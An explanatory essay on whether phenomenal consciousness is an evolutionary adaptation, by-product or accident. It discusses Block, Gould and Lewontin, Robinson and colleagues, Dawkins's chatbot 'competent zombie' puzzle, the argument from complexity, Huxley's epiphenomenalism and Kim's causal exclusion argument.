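# Whether consciousness is an evolutionary by-product of information processing in brains

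## What has to be explained and what a by-product is

Consciousness here means felt experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a bruise. It depends on brains, which natural selection shaped because they helped animals find food, avoid injury, learn and reproduce. Selection may also have favoured experience itself because it helped animals survive. Or experience may be a by-product of the brain processing that helped them, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood. A few philosophers think current evolutionary theory cannot account for experience at all.

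Many authors take it as obvious that consciousness must have a function. In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) cite the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who treats it as a given that consciousness evolved because it confers an advantage, and they call this a fallacy. The presumption has some appeal because striking features of animals, such as the elephant's trunk or the giraffe's neck, usually have adaptive explanations, and little in human life is more striking than being conscious. But something can matter to a person without mattering to reproduction, as watching films does. Robinson and colleagues also speculate that our sense of consciousness as central to life may itself be a side effect of being conscious. These points remove a reason for assuming that consciousness has a function, though they give no reason to deny that it has one. A more specific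 doubt is that the proposed functions tend to be abilities, such as learning or reasoning, and it is hard to show that these require any feeling.

### Two meanings of "consciousness"

Part of the difficulty is that the word "consciousness" is used for two different notions, which the philosopher Ned Block (1995) separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block thinks that nobody can define this without circularity and that one can at best point to examples. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block considers speech the least important of these, because he wants to allow that a chimpanzee's states can be access-conscious too.

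Block's example is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On his description, the person heard the drill all along, and so was phenomenally conscious of the noise throughout. The noise became access-conscious only at noon, when the person could mention it or act on it by closing the window. A sceptic could say instead that the noise was faintly accessible all morning, or that nobody experienced it until noon. The distinction does not depend on this example, however. In *Availability*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1997) accepts it as a distinction between concepts, because one can imagine either access or experience without the other.

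Only phenomenal consciousness poses the evolutionary puzzle. Access consciousness is defined by what the information does, and an animal that can use what it has seen to decide its next move has a plain advantage over one that cannot. The definition of phenomenal consciousness includes no such effect. Block complained that people shift from one to the other in their arguments. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field and make no deliberate use of what is there, although they can guess some of its features correctly. Several authors inferred that the function of consciousness is to make information usable. But these patients appear to lack both kinds of consciousness for that part of the field, so the lack of access alone could explain why they don't use the information deliberately.

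The puzzle can be avoided if the two kinds of consciousness are really one. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that a distinction between concepts may still pick out two aspects of a single biological phenomenon. If experience were the same thing as access, it would have the same function. Block rejects this identification. Robinson and colleagues leave the matter open and use "consciousness" on its own to mean the phenomenal kind, a convention worth adopting.

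### What brains do, described without experience

A small circuit in gastropod molluscs, the group that includes snails and slugs, illustrates what "information processing" means. Mikhalevich (2025) discusses it in *Consciousness at sea*. Sensory cells respond to a stimulus, and the circuit labels the incoming signal as rewarding or aversive. The label sets the motivation that leads the animal to approach or withdraw. The circuit also strengthens the memory of important stimuli, so the animal can learn from the encounter. "Information processing" need mean only that, at each step, the state of some cells depends on what happened upstream, and through that on something in the world, and affects what happens downstream.

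The description covers the path from sensor to movement without mentioning how anything feels. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, whose account of the circuit Mikhalevich uses, suspect the circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. Someone who thinks valence, the goodness or badness of a mental state, is by its nature felt would have to say the snail feels something. The two sides could still agree on what the circuit does at each step.

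Something similar holds for much larger brains. When a rat is in danger, its heart rate and blood pressure rise, and it freezes or flees. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2025) argues in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* that the circuits controlling these responses run in parallel with the circuits that produce the feeling of fear. If so, we can explain the freezing without assuming that the feeling causes it. LeDoux does not conclude that feelings have no effects, and he thinks that other behaviour does depend on conscious control.

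Even if neuroscientists had an account of this sort for everything a human brain does, it would apparently still leave open why the processing is accompanied by experience. Chalmers named this the hard problem. Philosophers illustrate it with zombies, imagined beings physically identical to conscious ones but without experience, and some argue that because zombies are conceivable, consciousness is not physical. A functional zombie duplicates only what a conscious being does, perhaps with silicon in place of neurons.

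Even a working functional zombie would not prove that experience does nothing in human beings. Block compares phenomenal consciousness to the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical machine might carry out the same computations without water, but the water still helps carry them out in the hydraulic one.

### Adaptations, exaptations, by-products and accidents

A trait can become universal in a species even if selection never favoured it. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) opens with the standard illustration, St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Two arches that meet at right angles leave a tapering triangular space between them, called a spandrel, so mounting a dome on four such arches always produces four spandrels. Each one in St Mark's holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring out one of the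 biblical rivers below. The spaces result from mounting the dome on arches, and the artists made use of them, but the design fits so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics.

Gould and Lewontin accused their fellow biologists of finding a use for a trait and then inferring that the trait exists for that use. They remarked that if blushing turned out to help people attract mates, this would not explain why blood is red.

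A by-product, or spandrel in the biological sense, is a trait that exists because it accompanies another trait that selection favoured. The navel, for example, has no function and is left over from the umbilical cord. The blind spot is another example. It exists because the fibres of the optic nerve leave the eye through a hole in the retina. Biologists used to think that this layout, with the fibres running on the inner side of the retina, was an unlucky accident. Robinson and colleagues report a newer consensus that it allows a special class of light-sensitive cells, which help to control the pupil and the daily rhythm, to get the light they need. A trait that seems to have no function may therefore turn out to have one, though the blind spot itself is a by-product on either account.

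An adaptation is a trait that spread because its effects helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, use the word only for features that selection built for their current role. They coined the term exaptation for useful features that arose in some other role, or in none. Their best-known example is feathers. In the scenario they discuss, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and flight came last. The basic feather would then be an exaptation for flight, while later changes to feathers and skeleton that improved flying would be adaptations for it. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle the matter. Fitch and colleagues note that fossils of feathered dinosaurs have since shown that feathers came before powered flight. The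 corresponding question about consciousness is harder because experience leaves no fossils.

Exaptation makes it harder to separate traits that have a function from traits that don't. Mikhalevich raises the possibility that consciousness could have begun as a by-product and acquired a use later, for instance in complex decisions. Robinson and colleagues group exaptation with adaptation because they are interested in whether selection favoured consciousness for something it does.

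An evolutionary accident is a trait that spread by chance. If a volcano kills most of the striped animals in a population, plain ones will be more common in the next generation, even if stripes were no disadvantage. Such random changes in the frequency of gene variants are called genetic drift. Gould and Lewontin give a rule for when drift can override selection. It uses the product of the population size, N, and the strength of selection, s, which is roughly the proportional difference that a variant makes to reproductive success. When Ns is around 1 or smaller, drift often carries a harmful variant to the whole population; when Ns is large, this seldom happens. In a population of 1,000, a variant that reduces reproductive success by a tenth of one per cent is at the boundary (1,000 × 0.001 = 1), while one that reduces it by five per cent (Ns = 50) has almost no chance of spreading to the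 whole population. Consciousness is therefore a plausible accident only if it did very little harm to reproductive success or spread in small populations.

Chance can also eliminate useful traits, so being useful would not have guaranteed that consciousness evolved. A new mutation that improves reproductive success by a small fraction s has a probability of only about 2s of establishing itself, so one with a one per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100.

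### The white horns

Some by-products are inseparable from the trait they accompany and others are not. Robinson and colleagues explain this important distinction with an invented species that evolves bright white horns. The horns are useful, but their whiteness is not, and it may make the animals easier for predators to see. For example, the horns might increase an animal's surviving offspring by 10 per cent, and their whiteness might reduce that gain by 3 percentage points.

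If the whiteness is an accidental by-product, horns of a duller colour are biologically possible, and sooner or later some animals will grow them. Those animals get the full 10 per cent advantage while their white-horned rivals get 7, so over the generations dull horns replace white ones. If the whiteness is a necessary by-product, no dull-horned animal ever appears, perhaps because the species can make horns only out of a white material, or because the same genes produce both the horns and the colour. White-horned animals then compete only with hornless ones, over which they have a 7 per cent advantage. Horns and whiteness would disappear together only if the whiteness did more harm than the horns did good, say 12 points against 10.

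If a harmful by-product has lasted a long time in a large population with enough variation for selection to act on, it must be a necessary one. A harmless by-product can last whether or not it is necessary. So if experience is a by-product and does some harm, for example by using energy, then none of the variants that arose carried out the same brain processes without experience and the harm it does.

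"Necessary" here means biologically necessary. Dull horns are easy to imagine, and other species may well have them. Similarly, even if we can imagine an unfeeling creature that does everything a human does, or an engineer could build one, experience may still be inseparable from the way animal brains do those things.

A trait can be inseparable from a useful one without being useful itself. Mikhalevich imagines that some quirk of development makes every bird feather blue. Every feathered wing would then be blue, but feathers of another colour would work just as well for flight. Similarly, showing that consciousness always accompanies the evaluation of things as good or bad does not show that selection favoured consciousness. That would take evidence that the evaluation works less well without consciousness.

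### Adaptive function and present causal role

Biologists use "function" in two senses, and arguments about consciousness often depend on which is meant. A trait's adaptive function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Its causal role is what it does in the organism now. The two are largely the same for a flying bird's wing feathers, but they differ for those of an ostrich, whose ancestors flew. Fitch and colleagues suggest that an ostrich's wing feathers may now serve for display or for regulating temperature.

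A trait with no adaptive function can still have effects. Robinson and colleagues give the example of the human cortex, whose pinkish-grey colour affects how it reflects light, though nobody thinks that selection favoured the colour. Consciousness could likewise be a by-product and still influence what people say and do. Epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness causes nothing physical, is a much stronger claim than the claim that consciousness is a by-product. Researchers can find out in the laboratory what a conscious brain does today that an unconscious one does not. This is evidence about the causal role of consciousness, but showing that consciousness has an adaptive function requires a further argument about ancestors.

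### Three answers

One view is that consciousness is an adaptation, meaning that it changed animals' behavior in ways that led them to leave more descendants. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025) adopt the working hypothesis that consciousness has a function. They do so because it yields testable predictions, and they acknowledge that the question remains unsettled.

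Another view is that consciousness is a by-product or an accident, which Robinson and colleagues defend as a serious possibility. On this view, selection favoured complex brains, and experience either came with them or spread by chance. This keeps consciousness within ordinary evolutionary theory, but it can't be accepted by default. Mikhalevich, drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, stresses that a by-product explanation has to identify the trait that selection favoured and the mechanism linking the by-product to it, which arguably makes it more demanding than an adaptive explanation.

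The remaining answer, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), is that evolution as biologists now understand it cannot explain consciousness. Robinson and colleagues call this an overreaction, because even if every adaptive account failed, consciousness could still be a by-product or an accident. That is a good reply to anyone who rejects the theory merely because consciousness seems to lack a function. It is much less effective against the hard problem, because calling experience a by-product of brain processing does not explain why the processing produces experience.

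## The argument that consciousness was not itself selected

Natural selection can favour a trait only if the trait affects how well its bearers survive and reproduce. In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson and colleagues imagine two animals that forage in exactly the same way but whose brains use different methods to work out where to go. If one method used more energy, selection would favour the other. If both used the same amount of energy and led to the same behaviour, selection would favour neither. The same would hold for a conscious animal and an unconscious one that did everything equally well. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already made this point in *Turing indistinguishability and the blind watchmaker* (2002), arguing that selection can no more distinguish between two such animals than we can.

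The argument also depends on the premise that an unconscious animal could do equally well. Robinson and colleagues point out that human brains do a great deal without conscious experience. Machines also perform many tasks that require mental capacities in people, such as playing chess, yet they do not appear to be conscious. We can explain everything these machines do without mentioning experience. According to the argument, an unconscious organism could therefore have performed any biological task that a conscious one performs. Selection cannot favour a property that makes no difference to such tasks, so consciousness must be a by-product or an accident.

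The argument's weak point is the step from "an unconscious organism could have done it" to "consciousness makes no difference". When Piccinini posted a draft of *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* online, a commenter named Ben objected that some organisms circulate their body fluids without a heart. This does not show that the human heart makes no difference to human circulation, or that selection favoured it for some other reason. Likewise, even if an unconscious creature could learn and plan as well as a person, experience might still help people to learn and plan.

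### Strong and weak adaptationism

Robinson and colleagues consider a reply of this kind and, in response, distinguish two versions of the view that consciousness is an adaptation. Strong adaptationism holds that no creature or machine could do certain mental tasks without consciousness. Weak adaptationism holds only that the animals that evolved on Earth cannot do them without it. Robinson and colleagues compare consciousness to DNA. Organisms elsewhere might copy themselves by some other genetic mechanism, but organisms on Earth need DNA to do it, and DNA plainly has a function.

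A single unconscious system that performed a task would refute strong adaptationism about that task, but not the weak version. Robinson and colleagues accept that the weak version gives consciousness a function, but they object that it makes consciousness one contingent trait among countless others, when we might have hoped it was indispensable. That may be disappointing, but it is not evidence against the view. Bats fly without feathers, yet feathers still help birds to fly. They add that if other creatures could manage without consciousness, we might as well explore the possibility that it adds nothing to our own mental powers. That possibility is worth exploring, but weak adaptationism gives no reason to believe it.

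The weak version also fits how selection works, since selection acts only on variants that arise. Suppose that some early animals used feelings to weigh danger against food, and left 5 per cent more offspring than relatives that could not weigh the two at all. The animals with feelings would take over the population. An unfeeling mechanism that would have worked just as well is irrelevant if no mutation ever produced it. However, this example assumes that the feelings did the weighing. If an unfelt process did the weighing and the feelings merely came with it, the same animals would have taken over and the feelings would be a by-product.

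It is hard to tell these two cases apart by looking at which abilities people lose when they lose consciousness. Maley, replying to Ben in the same discussion, said that removing a heart stops the circulation, whereas he and his co-authors hypothesise that creatures like us would lose no abilities if experience disappeared. But he also described how they could lose abilities even if experience is a by-product. The sound of a beating heart doesn't pump blood, but nobody can remove it without stopping the circulation, and experience might be tied to some useful brain process in the same way. Robinson and colleagues say something similar about epileptic seizures in which patients seem to lose both consciousness and the ability to form new plans.

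Another commenter, Eric Thomson, doubted that it makes sense to imagine removing experience alone. If a toothache is a complex neural process, then removing the toothache removes that process, and the sufferer no longer goes to the dentist. Maley was sympathetic to this picture of the brain but still asked why detecting damage should involve any experience, given how much the body does without it. Thomson answered that one can ask this about any scientific account of consciousness, whether or not the account gives consciousness a function. This seems right. The question is a version of the hard problem, and it does not favour the by-product view over weak adaptationism.

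### Three criteria for a by-product

Robinson and colleagues offer three criteria that a trait should meet before anyone classes it as a by-product, though they do not regard the list as complete. They do so because calling consciousness a by-product could look like a convenient way to label something nobody has explained.

One criterion, illustrated by the white horns, is that the trait must not be so harmful that selection would have removed it. Consciousness seems to meet this criterion, since it has existed for some time and Robinson and colleagues know of no evidence that it is seriously harmful. The closest they find is a proposal by Ajit Varki and Danny Brower (2013) that self-awareness, combined with an understanding of other minds, makes people anxious about death. But Varki and Brower think humans have so far coped by denying unpleasant facts, and self-awareness is not the same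 as experience. Meeting the criterion gives little support to the by-product view, because every useful trait meets it too.

Another criterion is that the trait should lack either an obvious benefit or a plausible route by which selection could have produced it, and preferably both. Robinson and colleagues think consciousness lacks both, because every proposal about its benefit or origin remains disputed. Mikhalevich discusses the example of global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain compete and the winner's information becomes available to the rest. Making information widely available is clearly useful, but the theory does not settle whether experience helps to do this or only results from it.

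Consciousness currently meets this criterion, but whether a trait meets it depends on how much biologists know. The seemingly backward layout of the retina would have met it until biologists found an advantage in that layout. An unexplained trait could be a by-product, but it could equally be an adaptation whose function nobody has found.

The remaining criterion is that there should be at least a hypothesis about which trait the by-product accompanies. Robinson and colleagues suggest the organisation of complex brains. Perhaps it is a law of nature that any system with enough tightly connected processing units is conscious, or any system that processes information powerfully enough. This is a hypothesis, so consciousness technically meets the criterion. With the navel, however, anyone can follow the steps from the umbilical cord to the scar. Nobody has established a law that complexity and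 experience go together, or described the steps that would connect them.

The philosopher David Rosenthal (2008) makes a more specific proposal about what consciousness is a by-product of. He holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. On this theory, a perception or desire has most of its useful effects whether or not it is conscious, and the ability to have thoughts about one's own mental states came with other useful mental developments. Robinson and colleagues credit him with an earlier version of the by-product view but note that it depends on his particular theory of consciousness. Someone who thinks that newborn babies feel pain without having thoughts about their own minds will not accept that theory or the evolutionary conclusion that depends on it.

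The psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan defended a later version in *Chasing the Rainbow* (2017). They argue that unconscious systems in the brain produce everything we are aware of, including a continuous personal narrative, and that awareness accompanies this activity as a rainbow accompanies sunlight and rain. They think the narrative has an evolutionary function, because people can share parts of it, but that awareness itself influences nothing. This is a stronger claim than Robinson and colleagues need.

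Flanagan made a more limited argument in 1995, that selection favoured sleep and that dreams are a side effect of what the brain does during it. In *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism* (2002), Polger and Flanagan use dreams to show that a kind of experience could have effects without being an adaptation. Robinson and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Kenneth Sufka (2000), that chronic pain is a harmful by-product of ordinary pain and the nervous system's capacity to change, both of which are useful.

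In both cases, it is much easier to identify an adaptation that the experience could be a by-product of than it is for consciousness in general. But neither case supports the general claim, because some experiences could be by-products even if the rest are adaptive. Sufka's account takes ordinary pain to be adaptive. Dreams might similarly occur because brains that evolved to have useful experiences while awake go on having experiences during sleep.

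The claim that consciousness is an evolutionary accident has even less support. If consciousness spread by genetic drift, it need not have reached everyone, and conscious and unconscious people could live side by side, as people with brown and blue eyes do. Robinson and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, remarking that zombies may be walking among us, but they do not identify any population in which this happened. Such zombies would do everything that matters for survival and reproduction, but they might differ from conscious people in some biologically useless behaviour that consciousness affects.

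### Chatbots as competent zombies

In 2015, Robinson and colleagues called machines with human-level intelligence "somewhat speculative". By 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins could use a chatbot to illustrate the premise for a general audience. *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (Dawkins, 2026) describes his nearly two days of conversation with Claude, made by Anthropic. In 1950, Alan Turing had imagined asking a machine for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Dawkins made the same request, and Claude wrote one in a couple of seconds, then others in Scots, in Gaelic and in the manner of Kipling and Keats. Dawkins also found its discussion of the novel he was writing very subtle.

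Dawkins then asked what consciousness is for if chatbots like this one lack it. A Darwinian expects such an elaborate faculty to provide some competence that an unconscious being could not have. But these chatbots seemed to him at least as competent as any evolved organism. If they are unconscious, he reasoned, a "competent zombie" could survive very well, and it is puzzling that natural selection did not produce such zombies instead.

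The puzzle arises only if the chatbot is unconscious, and Dawkins was inclined to think it is conscious. He told Claude, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" If he is right, Claude is not an example of competence without consciousness. Olle Häggström, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, defends him against the mockery that followed and thinks nobody knows how far consciousness extends beyond oneself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Nerve*, thinks Dawkins is very likely wrong, partly because Seth doubts that computation alone is enough for consciousness. Both accept that current chatbots pass Turing's test, so their disagreement is about consciousness rather than what the machines can do.

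More conversation would not resolve the question either. Anyone who accepts the argument that the same behaviour is possible with or without experience cannot use behaviour to show that a machine has no experience. In a blog reply to Dawkins, The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, makes the related point that one has to know something about the process that produces the responses. What one should infer from that process depends on which theory of consciousness is correct.

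The by-product view also has an internal tension. Robinson and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently powerful information-processing device might be conscious as a matter of natural law. If so, sufficiently powerful machines are conscious, and they cannot be examples of the same abilities without experience. Experience might still contribute nothing to the processing, in machines or in brains, but a defender of this version would have to support that claim another way.

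If Claude is unconscious, strong adaptationism about conversation and writing sonnets is false, because something unconscious does both. Weak adaptationism is unaffected. The example is also limited as evidence about evolution because, as Seth notes, companies train language models on a large proportion of everything humans have written. If humans wrote that text with the help of experience, an unconscious machine could have acquired from it an ability that would not have evolved without experience. Dawkins also moves quickly from competence in conversation to competence in surviving, which for an animal involves finding food, avoiding predators and raising young.

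*The Claude Delusion* (2026), a reply in Quillette, disputes the assumption that evolution could have chosen unconscious computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to rules. None of its components existed in the Precambrian seas, and symbols require language, which took natural selection a very long time to produce. This is a good reason to think that evolution could not have produced Claude directly, but it does not show that evolution had no unconscious alternative. The relevant alternative is a nervous system that controls behaviour without experience, as LeDoux thinks the circuits behind freezing and fleeing do.

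### Dawkins's three answers

One of Dawkins's three possible answers to his question is that consciousness is like the whistle on a steam locomotive, which contributes nothing to moving the engine. He takes the image from the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who used it to illustrate epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects. Dawkins also compares consciousness to the way computers designed for arithmetic turned out to be good at languages and chess. This comparison suggests a different view, because a computer's ability to play chess has many effects even though nobody built the first computers for it. The by-product view requires only that consciousness arose in something like this second way.

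The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), on the blog *Why Evolution Is True*, accepts that consciousness could be a by-product but thinks its appearance in animals that evolved later suggests that it gave them an advantage. This is weak evidence because complex brains evolved late, so consciousness would have appeared late even if it were a by-product of them.

Dawkins also suggests that pain has to hurt so that an animal cannot overrule it. If injury merely raised a painless "red flag" in the brain, the animal might ignore it in favour of some competing pleasure, for example by putting up with lethal bee stings to get honey. Coyne thinks this makes a lot of sense, and Seth calls it "not a bad idea", though he says consciousness science still has no good answer to the question of function. But a brain could apparently give an unfelt signal whatever priority it needed. Dawkins would have to show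 that evolved brains can achieve that priority only through feeling, or at least that they do in fact achieve it that way. The second claim would be enough for weak adaptationism.

Dawkins's third and last suggestion is that there may be a conscious way and an unconscious way of being competent. Life on Earth might have evolved the first while life on another planet evolved the second. Coyne objects that if the two ways are equally good, genes for consciousness have no advantage over genes for being a zombie. That is correct if both kinds of creature compete in the same population, but Dawkins imagines them on different planets. On Earth, the conscious way could have won against animals that lacked the competence altogether, in which case it was selected for what it did. This suggestion is very close to weak adaptationism, with the aliens corresponding to organisms that reproduce without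 DNA.

Häggström finds these suggestions unoriginal but instructive. *What is consciousness for?*, on Gideon's Substack, objects to the question itself because it assumes that consciousness is a capacity people use for something. Dawkins's locomotive whistle analogy allows that this assumption may be false. Still, the objection identifies the assumption that the by-product view rejects, and a chatbot's competence cannot settle whether that assumption is false for animals.

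### The argument from complexity

If nobody can agree on what consciousness does, it would help to be able to recognise an adaptation without knowing its function. Biologists often identify adaptations by comparing related species. In *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, Nichols and Grantham (2000) give the example of chimpanzees, which have much larger testes than gorillas or orangutans. Female chimpanzees often mate with several males, so a male that produces more sperm should father more offspring. Primate groups with this mating system do tend to have larger testes for their body size. Nichols and Grantham think the comparative method cannot yet help with consciousness, because there is no good test for which animals are conscious. If all vertebrates are, consciousness may also have evolved only once, leaving no unconscious vertebrates for comparison.

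Nichols and Grantham propose using complexity as evidence of adaptation instead. In the vertebrate eye, the cornea protects, the iris regulates the light, the lens focuses it and different cells in the retina respond to different wavelengths. Chance changes are very unlikely to produce and coordinate so many parts unless selection favours the intermediate results. A complex organ would also deteriorate over generations if selection did not maintain it. Nichols and Grantham extend the principle to organs whose function biologists do not yet understand, using the example of the lateral line, a sensory system along the sides of fish. If consciousness is complex in the same way, it is probably an adaptation, whatever it is for. It must then have affected survival or reproduction, which would also count against epiphenomenalism.

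Those who claim that consciousness is complex cite evidence from neuropsychology. As Robinson and colleagues summarise it, several subsystems have to cooperate to combine separate streams of sensory information into one unified experience. Robinson and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but reply that the combining may be unconscious. The unified experience could then be a by-product of a complex system that selection favoured for other reasons. They point out that breathing and blinking depend on complex systems that mostly run without our noticing, although we can be conscious of both.

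The sound of the heart shows how a trait could be organised without having been selected. It has a regular two-part rhythm because two sets of valves close one after the other. The rhythm is good evidence of an organised structure, and selection built that structure but did not favour the sound. The unity of experience might reflect the organisation of the brain in the same way.

Nichols and Grantham had considered a similar objection. According to Robinson and colleagues, Nichols and Grantham answered that the objector would have to show that the unconscious system responsible for the complexity is structurally distinct from the system for consciousness. Robinson and colleagues disagree, because if consciousness is a by-product, it need not have a separate system. Similarly, the heart has no separate organ for making its sound.

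In *Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?*, Stieg (2009) argues that Nichols and Grantham fail to show that phenomenal consciousness is a complex system. He suggests that a better way to show that consciousness is an adaptation may be to reject the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Mikhalevich also thinks that the claim of complexity needs independent evidence that nobody yet has. She suspects that the claim comes partly from the old idea that evolution progresses towards humans, which encourages people to mistake how much they value their own experience for how complex it is.

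The complexity argument supports the conclusion that selection favoured the machinery that unifies information. This conclusion extends to experience only if experience and the machinery are a single trait, and Mikhalevich points out that biologists have no agreed way of dividing an organism into traits. One approach counts features as parts of a single trait if selection favoured them for the same effect. Applying it here would require already knowing whether selection favoured experience, which is what the complexity argument was supposed to show.

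### Who has to prove what

Because the evidence is so thin, much depends on which view one accepts by default. Humphrey presumes adaptation in every living thing. In a passage that Mikhalevich quotes, he calls this our "default assumption" and applies it even to the central facts of consciousness. Polger and Flanagan are less confident. They think nobody has given a credible adaptive account of consciousness, Robinson and colleagues report, but they still treat selection as the null hypothesis because consciousness appears to be well adapted.

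Presuming that a trait has a function can be useful in research because it gives biologists something to test, and they may find the function, as they did with the retina. Mikhalevich distinguishes this policy from the claim that selection is the main force in evolution, and she leaves open whether consciousness researchers should adopt the policy. But adopting it would not be evidence that consciousness has a function. She would rather researchers asked how consciousness evolved than what its adaptive function is, since the second question presupposes that it has one.

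As Lloyd insists, by-product explanations are positive hypotheses too, and men's nipples illustrate the kind of evidence that can support one. Embryos of both sexes begin to form nipples before most sex differences develop. Selection favoured nipples in females because they feed the young, and males have them because male embryos share the early stages of development. This explanation specifies both the useful trait and how the useless one comes with it, and embryologists can check each step.

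Robinson and colleagues accept a similar standard. They say that establishing their view would require a thorough account of how consciousness arises in the brain and whether it contributes to what the brain does, and that we know too little to give one. Adaptationists need much the same knowledge to show that experience itself, and not just the processing that accompanies it, changed how animals behaved. The failure of the adaptive accounts proposed so far is a reason to take the by-product view seriously, but it cannot substitute for the missing account of how consciousness develops.

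## Whether a by-product can have effects

Calling consciousness a by-product does not imply epiphenomenalism, the stronger claim that experience has no physical effects. If epiphenomenalism is true, pain never causes a person to move or speak.

The sound of the heart, like the colour of the cortex, is a by-product that has effects. A doctor who hears an unusual noise through a stethoscope may repair a faulty valve and save the patient, but that benefit doesn't explain why hearts make sounds.

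People often confuse being a by-product with having no effects. In *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Dessalles and Zalla (1996) write that any evolutionary epiphenomenon is "fortuitous and neutral", meaning that it might not have existed and has no effect on survival. Their example is the human chin, which appeared when the face and jaw shrank. But if an animal's horns were white only as a by-product, and the whiteness attracted predators, the by-product would affect survival. Dessalles and Zalla deny that consciousness is fortuitous, because it systematically accompanies the analysis of sensory input. This is evidence that consciousness is not an accident, but a necessary by-product would accompany the analysis just as reliably. They recognise that selection might have favoured only the underlying neural mechanism, and they respond by proposing that the function of experience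 is to label perceptions and memories so that the brain can tell them apart.

The word "epiphenomenon" adds to the confusion, because biologists use it for a trait that wasn't selected for and philosophers use it for something that has no effects. Polger and Flanagan used "etiological epiphenomenalism" to mean the view that consciousness is not an adaptation. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini point out that Polger and Flanagan redefined the term later in the same essay, so that it requires consciousness to have physical effects.

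### Huxley's conscious automata

The modern debate about epiphenomenalism goes back to Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Descartes had held that animals are machines without consciousness. Huxley agreed that they are machines. He thought nobody could refute the claim that they lack consciousness, but he did not believe it, because consciousness seemed to him unlikely to have appeared suddenly in humans with no simpler forms before it, and because other vertebrates have the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend.

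Huxley's evidence came from injuries. A man whose spinal injury cuts his legs off from his brain feels nothing in his feet, yet his legs draw up if someone tickles the soles. Huxley inferred that a frog's spinal cord, once severed from the brain, is not conscious either. If an experimenter dabs acid on one side of such a frog, it wipes the acid off with the foot on that side. If he holds that foot, the frog eventually uses the other one.

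A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain can do more. When it sits on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs over the edge one leg at a time until it sits on the back of the hand. It jumps if something irritates its skin, and it avoids a book between it and the light, though it otherwise seems blind.

Huxley's human case was a French sergeant, a patient of a Dr Mesnet. A bullet had fractured the man's skull, and a few months later he began to have attacks that lasted 15 to 30 hours and came every 15 to 30 days. During an attack he walked, dressed and smoked as usual, but he did not react to pins or electric shocks and drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he sat down to write to his general, recommending himself for a medal. Mesnet pulled away the top sheet, and the man carried on writing on the one below. After Mesnet had done this several times, the sheet in front of the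 man held only his signature. He then ran his eyes over the otherwise blank page as if rereading the letter, and wrote in corrections where the missing words would have been.

Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether the man was conscious during the attacks. He relied on the frogs to make it plausible that the man was not.

Huxley saw no evidence that an animal's consciousness ever causes its movements, since a frog hops and swims "quite as well without consciousness" as with it. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not drive the engine. He applied the same reasoning to people and concluded that they are "conscious automata". In his view, when someone decides to raise an arm, a state of the brain causes the movement, and the feeling of deciding is only a sign of that state.

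By Huxley's own account, though, a frog without the front of its brain sits still until something disturbs it, and it will starve rather than feed itself. The sergeant did not notice his tobacco pouch when Mesnet held it in front of his eyes. The abilities that remained were largely responses to touch and practised routines. These cases show that well-adjusted movements can occur without the front of the brain, and perhaps without experience. They don't show that experience has no effect when a healthy frog hunts. They also don't show that it helps, because the surgery that may have removed the frog's experience also removed brain tissue.

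The whistle is also a poor example of something with no effects, because it uses steam, and people on the line hear it and get out of the way. It shows only that something can have no effect on the engine's machinery, which is also true of many things that have effects elsewhere.

Huxley's account also raises an evolutionary difficulty. He described the nervous system as having a special apparatus whose function is to produce sensations, emotions and ideas. If this apparatus did nothing else, it would use energy without benefiting the animal, and natural selection should have removed it. An epiphenomenalist therefore has to say that the apparatus also has some other useful function.

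### The causal exclusion argument

Contemporary philosophers rely less on evidence from injured frogs than on a general argument about causes, developed mainly by Jaegwon Kim. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini direct a version of it at property dualism, the view that conscious properties are non-physical properties of physical things. Suppose a man reaches for an aspirin because his head hurts.

1. Distinctness: the painfulness of the headache is a different property from any physical property of his brain.
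2. Completeness: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of his hand is a physical effect, so some physical event, presumably in his brain, was enough to produce it.
3. Exclusion: if an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause is also a cause of it.
4. Therefore the painfulness did not cause the movement, and in general non-physical properties have no physical effects.

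Distinctness is what property dualists believe. The case for completeness is that the laws of physics apply everywhere and have explained a great deal. A dualist can reject completeness, as Descartes did when he proposed that non-physical events slightly change the shape of a gland in the brain. If he were right, the physical account of motion would be false, because it allows no such change without a physical force.

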